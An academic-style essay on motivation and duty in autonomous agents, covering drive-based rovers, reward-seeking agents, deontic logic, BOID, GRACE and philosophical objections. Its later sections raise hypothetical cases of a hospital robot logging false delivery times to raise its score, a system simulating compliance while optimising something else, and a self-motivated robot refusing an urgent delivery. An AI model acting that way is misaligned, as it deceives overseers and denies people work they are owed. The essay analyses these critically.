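The panorama drive is at 96 after the first calibration, so nothing happens. The photograph takes another 20 units of time and brings the drive to 116. The rover now has the goal of taking a panorama, which no scientist requested on this occasion. The planner adds this goal to the current plan, and the timer returns to zero once the rover has taken the panorama.

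The energy drive works less well. The rover reaches the charger at waypoint 5 with exactly 40 units, which isn't below the threshold, so it drives on. At waypoint 3 it has 30 units and has to go back to recharge. Coddington's planner has no model of the battery and often leaves a new goal until the end of the plan. If the rover photographed objective 3 before returning to waypoint 5 by the same route, it would need 35 units, more than it has left.

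Coddington discusses this problem and tries a second design, which puts the thresholds into the planner's descriptions of actions. The rover can then drive somewhere only if it will still have enough charge when it arrives. Coddington tested three planners on this version. One reported that there was no plan, another ran out of time after 30 minutes, and the third found a plan that never broke a limit but included some unnecessary actions.

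The second rover manages its battery better, but it can't generate goals when nobody gives it any. So by Luck and d'Inverno's standard, moving the same thresholds from one component to another turns an autonomous agent into an instrument. This seems odd if autonomy is supposed to be a deep property of a system, but the move does change the rover's behavior. After taking the scientists' two photographs, the original rover would continue taking panoramas, while the second would stop.

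Coddington suggests a hybrid in which the planner enforces the limits that could strand the rover if broken, while separate drives generate the less critical goals. The hybrid would still need a way to choose between goals when it can't achieve them all, which Coddington leaves to future work.

### Motives with and without rewards

The rover gets nothing out of taking a panorama; it acquires the goal when a timer passes 100. Sloman thought that this kind of mechanism could be enough for a motive. In the 2009 paper that began with Hume, he argued against the assumption that every motive must serve the agent's interests or promise it a reward. He suggested that some motives arise by internal reflex. You blink at a puff of air without calculating the benefits, and perceiving something could trigger a new motive in a similar way. Sloman called this architecture-based motivation, since the motive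 comes from how the system is built.

Such a motive can still be useful. A young animal disposed to poke at unfamiliar objects may learn things that help it survive later, so natural selection can favour the disposition. The animal doesn't need to know about the benefit or expect to enjoy the poking.

Liu and Schubert (2011), in *Towards Self-Motivated, Cognitive, Continually Planning Agents*, take the opposite approach. Their agent, ME (Motivated Explorer), values goals only for what they are expected to add to its long-term total reward. It operates in a small simulated world with a home, a school, a gym, a company and a plaza. Every action has a value. Drinking is worth four times ME's current thirst, and answering a yes-or-no question from the user is worth 10. ME searches a few actions ahead, adds up the expected rewards and penalties of each sequence, performs the first action of the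 best one, and then plans again.

Suppose the hospital robot passes a corridor that isn't on its map. In a robot with Sloman's kind of reflex, seeing the corridor triggers the goal of mapping it. A robot like ME will map the corridor only if doing so is part of the most rewarding sequence of actions it can find. If a designer sets the reward for mapping to zero, and mapping leads to nothing else of value, the second robot stops exploring. The first robot has no reward to change, so the designer has to remove the reflex to stop it exploring.

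If no part of the first robot's program records or compares rewards, saying that the robot is rewarded by having mapped the corridor only restates that it achieved its goal. The reward-based design has an advantage when motives conflict, because it puts mapping, charging and delivering medicine on one scale, while a robot with reflexes needs some other way to choose between them.

Liu and Schubert compared three versions of ME over ten runs each. Over 40 actions, the reward-seeking version earned an average of 1260.85, and a version that chose at random among the available actions averaged −627.65. For the third version, they changed ME's expected rewards so that it pursued a single goal, eating pasta it had cooked itself. Scored by the original rewards, this version averaged 193.

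The comparison with the pasta-eater is less impressive than it looks. In the example run that Liu and Schubert print, the pasta-eater stops after 14 actions, once it has eaten its pasta. It scores about 13 points per action, against about 32 for the reward-seeking version. More importantly, the reward-seeking version was built to maximise the score. A user who only wanted pasta would have preferred the pasta-eater, which took five cooking lessons, earned some money, bought ingredients and cooked. The reward-seeking version also learned to swim, and in one run walked back and forth between the school and the gym.

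The experiment also shows that each approach can reproduce the behaviour of the other. To make ME pursue one goal, Liu and Schubert had to reward the steps towards it as well, such as by valuing each cooking lesson at 50. They call the resulting agent "deluded" because it overestimates how rewarding its goal is. A designer who shares Sloman's view would not consider an agent deluded if it simply had the goal.

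### A household robot on a desert island

Addison (2024), in *la VIDA*, considers a robot whose assigned goals no longer make sense. Alfred, a robot butler, loses its client family during a sea voyage and ends up on an unfamiliar island. It still works perfectly well, but there are no floors to vacuum or clothes to wash. The question is whether it should switch itself off or find something else to do.

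Addison gives Alfred an "identity profile" containing its roles, beliefs, personality and values. Its personality has five factors, including conscientiousness, and its ten values include achievement and conformity. Alfred also has needs for autonomy, achievement, power and affiliation. When it has too few goals, it rules out candidate goals that are currently impossible, such as cooking when there is no food, and ranks the rest by usefulness and fit with its profile. A record of past successes and failures influences later choices.

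The design also includes a mood level, which Alfred can raise by strolling on the beach or lower by meditating. Addison leaves the full use of mood in controlling planning and action to later work.

The experiment compared a version with this motivation system to one without it, using 100 runs of up to seven goals. The motivated version accumulated more utility on average, but the two versions had different goals available:

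| Goal | Utility | Unmotivated version, family home | Motivated version, island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 17 | | Yes |
| Farm | 16 | | Yes |
| Maintain itself | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| Clean an area | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Explore | 6 | | Yes |
| Recharge | 4 | Yes | Yes |

The average utility of the available goals is 9 at home and 11 on the island. So if every goal succeeded, a robot that chose at random, without any motives, would do better on the island. Only the motivated version had the two most useful goals. According to the 2025 journal version, the utilities were randomly generated, so a utility of 17 for cooking doesn't reflect how much cooking would help anyone.

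Addison calls the results "far from conclusive" and suggests repeating the experiment with other random values. That would help, but the unmotivated version also needs to run on the island with the same six goals. So far, the experiment shows that the program runs and picks goals from its library, but not that the identity profile improves the choice.

### Needs for a conversational agent

A program that only talks to people may have no physical needs, such as keeping a battery charged. In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) propose other needs for such a program, including competence, reducing uncertainty, affiliation and legitimacy (staying within ethical and safety limits). They build on OpenPsi, an older family of designs in which needs influence both what an agent pursues and how it thinks. They also name CLARION, Ron Sun's model of the mind,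 as a close precursor because it combines fast motivational signals with slower symbolic goals.

Each need has a target $t_i$ and a current level $n_i$. The gap between them produces an urge:

$$u_i = \omega_i\,\phi_i(t_i - n_i)$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the importance of the need and $\phi_i$ is a function that can make the urge grow sharply as the gap widens. The program should keep each need within an acceptable range rather than maximise it. For example, a companion program with a need to nurture should stop comforting someone who is already fine.

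The design has ten stages, from interpreting what the user wrote to learning from the result. The urges set the program's general style, such as how quickly it acts and how much detail it considers. The program then appraises the situation, generates possible actions with some help from a language model, and chooses among them. The actions are abstract types such as "empathise" or "clarify", and the program writes the text afterwards. It can also choose to stay silent.

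Mikeda and Goertzel work through two examples by hand. In the first, a distressed student arrives, and the companion program responds with empathy and then guides a breathing exercise. In the second, someone asks a research program for the literature on sleep and memory. The program's need to reduce uncertainty rises, and it asks a clarifying question before it searches.

The program scores an action under each goal by combining the considerations in its favour, then reducing the result if there are objections. It adds up these scores, weighted by each goal's importance. Mikeda and Goertzel say that strong objections have "veto-like force", but a complete objection under one goal only reduces that goal's contribution to zero, so the action can still be chosen. Suppose nurturing and legitimacy each have a weight of 0.5. An action that scores 0.9 for nurturing and 0 for legitimacy gets 0.45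 in total, which beats a harmless action that scores 0.4 for both and gets 0.4. To get a real veto, the designer would have to enter the objection under every goal or check it separately.

A test might have revealed this, but Mikeda and Goertzel report none. They describe their paper as an architectural synthesis, not "a complete implemented system". It specifies the needs, equations and stages, and recommends an order for building them. It provides no evidence that a program with these needs would behave better than an ordinary language model with good instructions.

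### Whether drives only move the designer's choice back

All these systems get their motives from a designer. Someone chose 100 as the threshold for the rover's panoramas, and Liu and Schubert leave the reward functions to the user. Alfred's goal library is written by hand. Addison (2022), in a dissertation abstract, complained that the behaviour of agents based on models of human behaviour often still reflects what their designers expect and want. It's hard to see how a list of values chosen by a designer could avoid this.

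The objection is strongest for simple drives. The rover's energy drive produces a recharging goal in the same circumstances as the maintenance goal "if the battery is below 40, then the rover recharges", which is like the one Kowalski gave his fox. If the maintenance goal is just an instruction from the designer, it's unclear why the drive should count as the rover's own motive.

Sloman separates the origin of a motive from what makes it a motive. As Luck and d'Inverno summarise his view, the key feature of a motive is its role in processing, particularly how the system uses it to decide what to do. On this view, hunger is a motive even though nobody chooses it, and the rover's drive could also be one, even though a programmer chose every number in it.

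Sloman's reply is a good answer to someone who thinks that a programmed motive can't be a real one. But anyone who accepts it can't also hold that assigned goals alone make a system an instrument. If a motive's origin doesn't matter, a nurse's request to the delivery robot can also become a motive, as long as it has the right role once the robot has adopted it.

The remaining distinction is in how the systems work. A robot with drives can produce new goals when nobody gives it any, and its goals change with its own condition. A robot with one timer has a little of this ability, and one with twenty interacting drives that it adjusts through experience has much more. A difference of degree fits the evidence better than a sharp line between instruments and autonomous agents, though it makes the view less distinctive.

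### The cost in predictability

A nurse who assigns a robot its only goal knows what it is trying to do, but if the robot generates its own goals, she also needs to know the state of its drives. The rover has four drives with simple thresholds, so there are 16 possible combinations of crossed and uncrossed thresholds. With ten drives there would be 1,024. The order of events also matters. If the rover had started with one unit less charge, it would have arrived at waypoint 5 with 39 units and could have recharged there.

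A system that generates its own goals may not do what its users ask. In Luck and d'Inverno's framework, an autonomous agent helps others only when doing so serves its own motivations, so others have to negotiate with it or persuade it to adopt a goal. In their 1995 formal version, the agent adopts a requested set of goals only if nothing in its repository would serve its motivations better. A hospital robot built this way could refuse an urgent delivery because recharging would serve its motivations better.

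ME has a milder version of this problem. Answering a question is worth 10 and drinking is worth four times ME's thirst, so drinking is worth more once its thirst exceeds 2.5. If ME compared only those two actions, it would answer promptly when its thirst was 2 and make the user wait when it was 3. The user can't predict this without knowing how thirsty ME is.

Luck and colleagues recognise that people will want guarantees before they let software act for them. They compare this to training an employee, who gets more freedom as the employer comes to trust their work. They also discuss systems whose independence a user can adjust, but it isn't clear who should decide when to adjust it or how often to check.

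Explicit motives make some of this easier to investigate. If the rover turns back towards waypoint 5, an engineer can find the battery reading and the threshold that caused the turn. Mikeda and Goertzel want their program to keep similar records, though they acknowledge that a system might learn to simulate compliance while optimising for something else. An explanation after the event is also less useful if a patient has already waited too long for medicine.

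Designers can limit the surprises by restricting which goals a system may generate. Alfred won't rob a bank, because that isn't among the six goals in its library. But the restriction also limits how the system can respond to situations nobody anticipated, and handling those was the reason for giving it motives. If a sailor washed up injured on the beach, Alfred could cook, farm, explore, clean, maintain itself or recharge, but it couldn't adopt the goal of treating the sailor's wounds.

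## The view that duties can give a machine its reason to act

Alfred's library contained no goal of treating a sailor's wounds, but Addison could have given the robot a general duty to help anyone who is injured. That duty would apply on the island as well as at home, whatever the state of Alfred's battery. Some researchers therefore look to duties for reasons to act that drives and assigned goals don't provide. They want a machine to work out what it ought to do and then do it for that reason.

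### Obligation and permission in formulas

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Its standard version adds one symbol to ordinary logic: $\bigcirc P$ means that it ought to be the case that $P$. Something is forbidden if its opposite ought to be the case, and permitted if it is not forbidden, so "$P$ is permitted" becomes $\neg\bigcirc\neg P$. Two of the axioms are:

$$\bigcirc(P \rightarrow Q) \rightarrow (\bigcirc P \rightarrow \bigcirc Q)$$

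$$\bigcirc P \rightarrow \neg\bigcirc\neg P$$

Suppose it ought to be the case that if a hospital robot delivers a drug, it logs the delivery. By axiom K of standard deontic logic, if the robot ought to deliver the drug, it also ought to log the delivery. Under axiom D, whatever is obligatory is also permitted, which rules out contradictory duties.

The logic deliberately leaves out a simpler formula:

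$$\bigcirc P \rightarrow P$$

A rule that whatever ought to happen does happen would mean that nobody could ever break a duty. Without that rule, the robot can't infer "the robot delivers" from "the robot ought to deliver", and even that inference wouldn't make it deliver anything. This is the same gap between belief and action, but it is easier to miss here because the word "ought" already sounds motivating.

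Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) argue in *The BOID Architecture* that an autonomous agent can violate its obligations, for example when it has a stronger desire. They are answering the objection that programs don't need explicit duties because programmers write them to behave ideally. A designer who wants to reason about violations has to represent the duty separately from the behaviour.

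The designer then has to connect the machine's duties to its actions. One way is to use the duties as a filter. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes an architecture called NoA, which excludes actions that violate the agent's norms, and another called NBDI, which selects only desires that comply with them. But a filter only removes options, so a robot with no goals and a duty not to harm anyone can remain idle forever without breaking that duty.

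Duties can also produce goals. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, represent obligations and norms separately from goals, as sources of motivation alongside desires. Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, describe a component that merges beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires into goals. With this design, a duty to help the injured could start Alfred moving towards the sailor. But if duties and desires both produce goals, the designer must decide which take priority when they conflict.

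### Proving that an action is permissible

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006), Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello wanted to know in advance that a robot in a hospital or on a battlefield would behave ethically. They proposed that the robot should perform only actions it can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans, and should do everything obligatory as far as conflicts between actions allow. If the automated reasoning can't produce an answer, the robot suspends its behaviour while human overseers work one out.

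Bringsjord and colleagues' best argument is that proofs justify more trust than tests do, because a proof covers every case that fits its premises, while a robot that has passed a thousand tests may still fail the next one. They also want proofs in a style that people can follow, so that an overseer can check why the robot classifies an action as permissible. They point out that ethicists already express their theories as sentences and argue about them logically. However, a valid proof can lead to a false conclusion if one of its premises is false. If the records list a syringe of potassium as saline, for example, the robot may validly prove that a fatal injection is permissible.

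They illustrate the method with two robots in an intensive care unit. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support, and could end that support to provide organs for five other people. Robot R2 looks after a patient in severe pain, and could delay an expensive painkiller to save money. Write $\text{Ought}_R(P)$ for "robot $R$ ought to see to it that $P$" and $\text{Does}_R(P)$ for "robot $R$ sees to it that $P$". The most humane of four candidate ethical codes, $O^*$, then implies:

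$$\text{Ought}_{R1}(\neg\textit{terminate}) \wedge \text{Ought}_{R2}(\neg\textit{delay})$$

The best outcome requires the robots to do these things, so Bringsjord and colleagues add an assumption:

$$\text{Ought}_R(\text{Ought}_R(P)) \rightarrow \text{Does}_R(P)$$

Bringsjord and colleagues assume that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that $P$, then it sees to it that $P$. They call such obligations "stringent" and compare the assumption to a known theorem about necessity. It is a restricted form of the formula that whatever ought to be the case is the case, which standard deontic logic leaves out. Like Rao and Georgeff's axiom that an agent attempts what it intends, it holds only for robots built to satisfy it. The robots' ethical codes contain only a single "ought", so somebody still has to show that the obligations are stringent. Bringsjord and colleagues leave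 this to human overseers with interactive reasoning software.

Given that the obligations are stringent, a theorem prover can show that the best outcome follows from $O^*$ and from none of the other three codes. But the same assumption implies that robots given $J^*$, one of the other codes, will do what it requires: R1 will end life support and R2 will withhold the painkiller. The method makes robots follow whichever code their overseers choose, as Bringsjord and colleagues intended, and they express no preference between ethical theories.

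They implemented the reasoning for this example. They had previously implemented a similar system for a logic of knowledge. The intensive care unit is imaginary, and they report no trial with physical robots.

They also admit that robots will have to deal with people who break their duties. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 why this is hard for standard deontic logic. Consider a surgeon named Jones:

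- Jones ought to perform a lifesaving operation.
- It ought to be the case that if he performs it, he tells the patient that he will.
- If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
- He doesn't perform it.

The first two statements imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, and the last two imply that he ought not to. The logic doesn't allow both, so describing a possible situation has produced a contradiction. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that reasoned this way could prove any action permissible, including those that the proof requirement was supposed to prevent. Other deontic logics can handle such cases, and Bringsjord and colleagues were trying to adapt and mechanise them.

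### How an ordering makes an agent selfish or dutiful

The BOID architecture is named after its four components: beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each component contains rules of the form "if this, then that". The agent starts from its observations and applies one rule at a time. It can apply a rule only if the rule's condition is among its conclusions so far and the result doesn't contradict them. After each new conclusion, it returns to its beliefs to work out what follows. An early conclusion can block a later one, so the order of the components determines which one takes priority in a conflict.

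Broersen and colleagues give the example of an agent who intends to go to a conference. It believes that a secretary has already booked an expensive flight. It is obliged not to spend too much, which with this flight means staying in a cheap hotel, but it would like a better one. Two versions of the agent differ only in whether obligations or desires come first:

| Step | Order BIOD | Order BIDO |
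|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The flight is expensive | The flight is expensive |
| Intentions | Go to the conference | Go to the conference |
| Next component | Obligation: don't spend too much | Desire: stay in a good hotel |
| Beliefs again | The hotel has to be cheap | The trip will cost too much |
| Last component | The desire for a good hotel is blocked | The obligation not to overspend is blocked |

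The first agent is what Broersen and colleagues call social, and the second is selfish. (The table includes a belief missing from their published rules, that an expensive flight and a good hotel together cost too much. Without it, the rules allow the selfish agent to book both and still conclude that it hasn't overspent.)

Six of the 24 possible orders put beliefs first. An agent that puts desires before beliefs is prone to wishful thinking. For example, it may conclude that it is taking a long vacation even though it can't get time off work.

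Where intentions rank also matters. Suppose our hospital robot intends to recharge, then acquires an obligation to deliver insulin, and can't do both. If its order is BIOD, it recharges unless something makes it reconsider its intentions, whereas if its order is BOID, it delivers the insulin. Both orders put obligations above desires, so a designer who asks for a "dutiful" robot hasn't specified which of these it will do.

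Ranking whole components is also rather crude, because if obligations come before desires, the most trivial obligation overrides the strongest desire. If charging were only a desire, a robot with a duty to keep out of the corridor during visiting hours would let its battery run flat rather than cross the corridor to its dock.

The order also does not settle a conflict between two obligations. Broersen and colleagues discuss Al, who has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris, and who must tell Bob if he isn't going to do Bob's task. Bob's task may be trivial, but failing to tell him could damage Al's reputation. To account for such consequences, BOID works out each complete set of conclusions before it chooses one. Broersen and colleagues leave open how it should choose, and say that all the suggested methods, which include picking a set at random, have drawbacks.

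They wrote a prototype in Prolog, a logic programming language, and included the examples from their paper. The prototype lets a designer check whether an agent type behaves as expected, though not in a realistic setting. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID*, developed the architecture further to make explicit how an agent adopts and ranks goals.

### Reasons that must hold for everyone

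In BOID, a designer can turn a dutiful agent into a selfish one by swapping two letters. John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim think duty and action are much more closely connected. Their *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018) derives ethical principles from the conditions that an agent's reasons must meet to be coherent, and states the principles in a formal logic. Hooker's *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) develops the argument as it applies to machines.

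This view starts from the difference between action and mere behaviour. A mosquito's bite has only a physical explanation, so it is not an action. Holding your breath to stop hiccups has a physical explanation too, but we can also explain it by your reasons. Hooker thinks a robot's behaviour could count as action even if its owner could predict all of it from the robot's code. Suppose a household robot leaves the dishes unwashed and explains that its mechanic found rust in its joints and told it to avoid water. If it can routinely give explanations like this, its owner can reasonably treat it as an agent.

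The next premise is that the validity of a reason doesn't depend on who has it. If convenience justifies one agent's lie, it justifies a lie by anyone who finds lying convenient. An agent must therefore be able to believe that its reasons would still justify the act if everyone who had those reasons acted the same way. Lying for convenience fails this test, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe the lies and telling them would be pointless. On Hooker's view, the liar's reasons therefore can't explain the lie, and the lie is not really an action. This view implies that all genuine actions are ethical, and that a truly autonomous machine is an ethical one.

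We could apply the test to a hospital robot with the rule "if a delivery is late and a false time would prevent a complaint, log a false time". If every robot followed this rule, staff would stop trusting the logs and a false time would no longer prevent complaints, so the rule fails. But some lies pass the test. Someone who lies to protect a refugee wants to keep the refugee's location from the authorities. If everyone in that position lied, the authorities would probably stop believing them but still wouldn't learn the location.

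To apply the test, a machine needs to know facts about the world, such as how staff respond to unreliable logs. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson therefore propose combining ethical reasoning with empirical observation.

The argument answers someone who asks why a rational agent should care about duty, but it is much less helpful to someone who has to build such an agent. If the robot logs a false time, Hooker can say that it has failed to act, but the log is still false. Hooker writes that an ethical machine won't reprogram itself to get round its ethics, because doing so would be unethical. This is reassuring only if the machine already does what its ethical reasoning requires, which is what needs explaining. Hooker reports no implementation, but suggests that engineers could perhaps train a neural network to produce reasons for its output and then apply ethical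 tests to those reasons. Hooker also expects that some autonomous machines will be "clever scoundrels", and recommends safeguards.

A hospital might not want a robot with this kind of autonomy even if it could buy one. Hooker argues that people would have to respect the machine's autonomy in return, so the hospital couldn't ethically scrap an obsolete robot that still behaved well. Wright and Sparks (2023) defend a more modest aim in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*. They want machines to respond to reasons about which ends are worth pursuing, but doubt that machines will ever have the freedom that Kantian autonomy requires.

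### Separating moral reasons from the task

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, don't require the acting part of a machine to be moral at all. They object to designs in which a single learned policy handles both how to achieve a goal and what is permissible. If such a system does something wrong, it is hard to find out why, and the people affected have no explicit rule to challenge. GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt) divides the work between three modules:

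- The Moral Module uses explicit rules to determine which types of action are permissible.
- The Decision-Making Module contains the original agent, which may be a language model, and chooses the most useful action of a permissible type.
- The Guard checks the chosen action and can block it.

Each rule in the Moral Module is a default that connects a fact to a type of action the fact favours. A priority ordering resolves some conflicts between the rules. A Moral Advisor, such as a human overseer or a committee, can correct the system by saying what it should have done and for what reason.

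Jahn and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist that starts with a rule to protect private information and a stronger rule to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the Moral Module permits only actions that protect it, and the therapist does nothing. The Moral Advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The module adds this as a rule and ranks it above the privacy rule, the only one that had applied.

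Next, the patient sends the same message but asks the therapist not to intervene. The new rule defeats privacy but has no ranking against the patient's wishes, so the Moral Module permits either reporting the risk or respecting the request. The Decision-Making Module must choose, and in the example it proposes a call to report the risk. The Guard checks details such as whether the number belongs to an emergency service.

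With GRACE, an overseer can easily see after the first message that a rule about reporting was missing, and can add it without retraining the language model. But the second message shows a weakness. When the moral rules give no answer, the hardest moral choice is left to the module meant to handle usefulness. A differently trained language model might respect the patient's request because that keeps him talking. The advisor could rank the two rules afterwards, but the patient may already have come to harm. A safer design could call a human in such cases, as Bringsjord and colleagues recommend, though someone would have to be available quickly.

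One proof of concept applies GRACE to reinforcement learning, and another applies it to language models. Jahn and colleagues are still developing the full system. They plan to measure how much moral guidance reduces performance, how reliably the system follows its norms, and how well it incorporates advice from real overseers.

### McDermott's objection about temptation

In 2008, the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that reasoning about ethics is easier than facing an ethical decision, because someone who faces an ethical decision has interests that conflict with what they ought to do. For example, a nurse who has given a patient the wrong dose knows that she ought to report it, but she might lose her job if she does. A program with the rule "report every dosing error" would reach the same conclusion, but it has no competing interest, so on McDermott's view it has reasoned about ethics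 without facing an ethical decision.

In his chapter *What Matters to a Machine?* (2011), McDermott argued that automating ethical behaviour in general would require "solving all of AI", and that even this might not be enough. He observed that researchers in machine ethics had mostly studied the evolution of altruism, ways to constrain programs, and ethical reasoning, and had said little about what would make a machine ethical or unethical.

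BOID agents can have desires that oppose their obligations. In the conference example, however, the social agent's earlier conclusions block its desire for a good hotel before the agent processes that desire. McDermott could reasonably call this a constraint rather than a temptation, so BOID may not supply the missing conflict.

The best reply is that people want ethical machines mainly for what the machines will do, and people act worse when they are tempted. The machine ethicists Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson make the related point, in Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, that when duties conflict, people are likely to emphasise whichever one lets them rationalise serving their own interests. The nurse might tell herself that reporting the error would only upset the patient's family, but a program that gains nothing from silence has no reason to favour that excuse.

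McDermott may well be right about whether a machine deserves moral credit. Someone who risks her job to report an error is more admirable than a program that risks nothing by doing so. But a report of a wrong dose is equally useful to the patient from either of them. A robot does need to allow for temptation in the people it works with, for instance by expecting that a tired nurse may skip a check, but it could learn this from past records without being tempted itself.

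A machine without feelings can still have an incentive to break its duties. Suppose a hospital scores its delivery robot on how many deliveries arrive on time, and the robot plans to maximise its score. Logging a false time for a late delivery would then help the robot, much as silence would help the nurse. The hospital needs the duty to keep an honest log to outweigh the score in this case, and it can test this by delaying a delivery and comparing the log with the ward clock.

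## The view that such systems have no goals except in our descriptions

Logging a false time raises the hospital robot's score, but a sceptic would deny that it helps the robot. Silence helps the nurse because she has rent to pay and would hate to lose her job. The robot's program compares the scores of two plans and carries out the higher-scoring one. People describe this as pursuing a goal, but on the sceptic's view the goal exists only in their description.

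### Haugeland's and Searle's objections

In a 1979 discussion of what it takes to understand ordinary language, the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Lancaster University's lecture notes *The Prospects for AI* retell his story of a friend whose pet rat took fright at a dog and ran up the leg of her jeans. Any movement might have crushed it, so she sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled it out, to applause from passers-by. Someone translating "sheepishly" into German must choose between several words, which suggest being simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland thought that a translator could choose correctly only by appreciating how embarrassing the incident was, and that embarrassment requires a sense of self.

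The story is now a much weaker test of machines. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, accepts that language models now meet the challenges that defeated the logic-based programs of Haugeland's day, but argues that they still don't understand. Lemelin takes "giving a damn" to mean care and the capacity to take responsibility, and denies that a designer can supply these by adding a module to a system that lacks understanding. If Lemelin is right, a drive that rises as the battery drains wouldn't make the robot care about its battery.

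Haugeland set a lower standard for deciding whether a machine plays chess. He required a consistent way to identify its inputs and outputs and a reliable way to interpret them as moves, but no evidence that the machine minded losing. Anyone still sceptical could play against it.

In the Chinese Room argument, which Banapana's *Haugeland 1997* summarises, the philosopher John Searle imagined an English speaker who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the instructions to pass out correct answers that he doesn't understand. Searle concluded that the symbols have meaning only for the people outside. On his view, any purposes a program seems to have likewise come from the people who write and use it.

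Suppose a programmer replaces "medicine" with "K4" and "ward" with "K9" everywhere in the hospital robot's program. Its planner will find the same plan, so the plan doesn't depend on the English words. Rapaport replies to Searle in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* that the meaning of an expression is the role it plays in the whole system of expressions. But if the planner runs on a desktop computer with no robot attached, the same system of expressions might describe a hospital or a board game with the same layout. In that case, Searle seems to be right that the user decides what the goal is about.

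The reply is stronger if we include the robot's body. "K4" enters the knowledge base when the camera detects medicine, and the gripper then closes on medicine. The same box would arrive on the ward even if a user declared that it was all a board game. The robot's purpose came from the designer who built these connections, but it doesn't depend on anyone continuing to attribute it to the robot. Luck and d'Inverno's cup stops serving a goal when people stop using it, whereas the robot would keep making its scheduled deliveries even if everyone in the hospital forgot about them.

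### Dennett's stances and McCarthy's thermostat

The philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed that goals depend on how we describe a system, but he didn't think this made them fictions. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* describes the three "stances" from which Dennett thought we can predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we calculate the voltages in the robot's motors. From the design stance, we reason about how its parts work, such as a low battery reading triggering the docking routine. From the intentional stance, we assume that the robot wants the medicine on the ward, believes it is in the pharmacy, and acts rationally, so we expect it to go to the pharmacy. Dennett thought we should move to the intentional stance only if it makes our predictions more accurate or less laborious, and that if it does, the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

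John McCarthy defended a similar view in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He argued that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief or a want to a machine when this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. His simplest example was a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on.

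Searle found it absurd that McCarthy ascribed beliefs to thermostats. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes him calling this his favourite of the exaggerated claims made for computers. But McCarthy had admitted that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. He chose the example because it is simple enough to show what ascribing a belief involves, and partly to provoke people.

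McCarthy also gave an example in which ascribing beliefs to a machine was useful. When the upstairs of his house was too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither was mistaken; the downstairs controller had tried to turn off the water, but a valve was stuck. He would even say that a thermostat with its wires cut still knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so helps whoever has to repair it. We could say the same of the hospital program that proved an injection would save a patient and then did nothing.

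One worry about this approach is that it might let us ascribe goals to anything. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, namely one that gives 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else. By this standard, a stone lying on the ground has the goal of lying still. McCarthy's criteria exclude the stone because they favour the ascription with the fewest beliefs that still accounts for what a thing does, and a stone that doesn't change or act needs none. Dennett's test excludes it too, since ascribing a goal to the stone doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from physics.

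### Whether a stored formula settles the matter

An engineer can open a symbolic planner's memory and find the formula "medicine at ward" in the place reserved for goals. Finding it there doesn't settle whether the planner has goals except in our descriptions. McCarthy hoped that the sentences a designer explicitly builds into a program would meet his criteria, and wrote that it would be somewhat embarrassing if an entirely different set met them equally well.

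But suppose a bug makes the planner read its goal from the wrong address, which always contains "robot at dock". The robot will stay at the dock while "medicine at ward" remains in memory. Anyone watching would correctly ascribe the dock goal to it, because no procedure is working to put medicine on the ward. The engineer can test whether the "medicine at ward" formula controls the robot's behaviour by changing it to "medicine at laundry" and seeing whether the robot takes medicine there.

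A stored formula is evidence of a goal, and an engineer can test that evidence by editing the formula. A goal in Dennett's sense doesn't require a formula, since a thermostat has such a goal without one. Whether we should ascribe goals to a machine that has no formula depends partly on what it does when its surroundings change.

### Three robots and a blocked corridor

Three hypothetical robots behave identically on a normal day. Each drives to the pharmacy, picks up the medicine, takes the corridor to the ward and puts it down.

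- The table robot has a lookup table that gives a motor command for each step of the trip.
- The rule robot has production rules, including "if you have the medicine and the corridor is clear, take the corridor" and "if you have the medicine and the corridor is blocked, take the courtyard".
- The planning robot has a map, the goal "medicine at ward" and a planner, which it runs again whenever its sensors contradict its model.

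| Change | Table robot | Rule robot | Planning robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trolley blocks the corridor | Pushes against the trolley, then puts the medicine down beside it | Takes the courtyard | Takes the courtyard |
| The courtyard gate is locked as well | Does the same again | Waits at the gate | Goes through the basement |
| The medicine is now in a store room, and the records show this | Closes its gripper on nothing and drives to the ward | Waits at the empty shelf | Fetches it from the store room |

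The trolley reveals the limits of the table robot but not those of the rule robot, because the rule robot's programmer anticipated blocked corridors. Only a second obstacle distinguishes the rule robot from the planning robot. But the planning robot would also get stuck at the gate if its map left out the basement.

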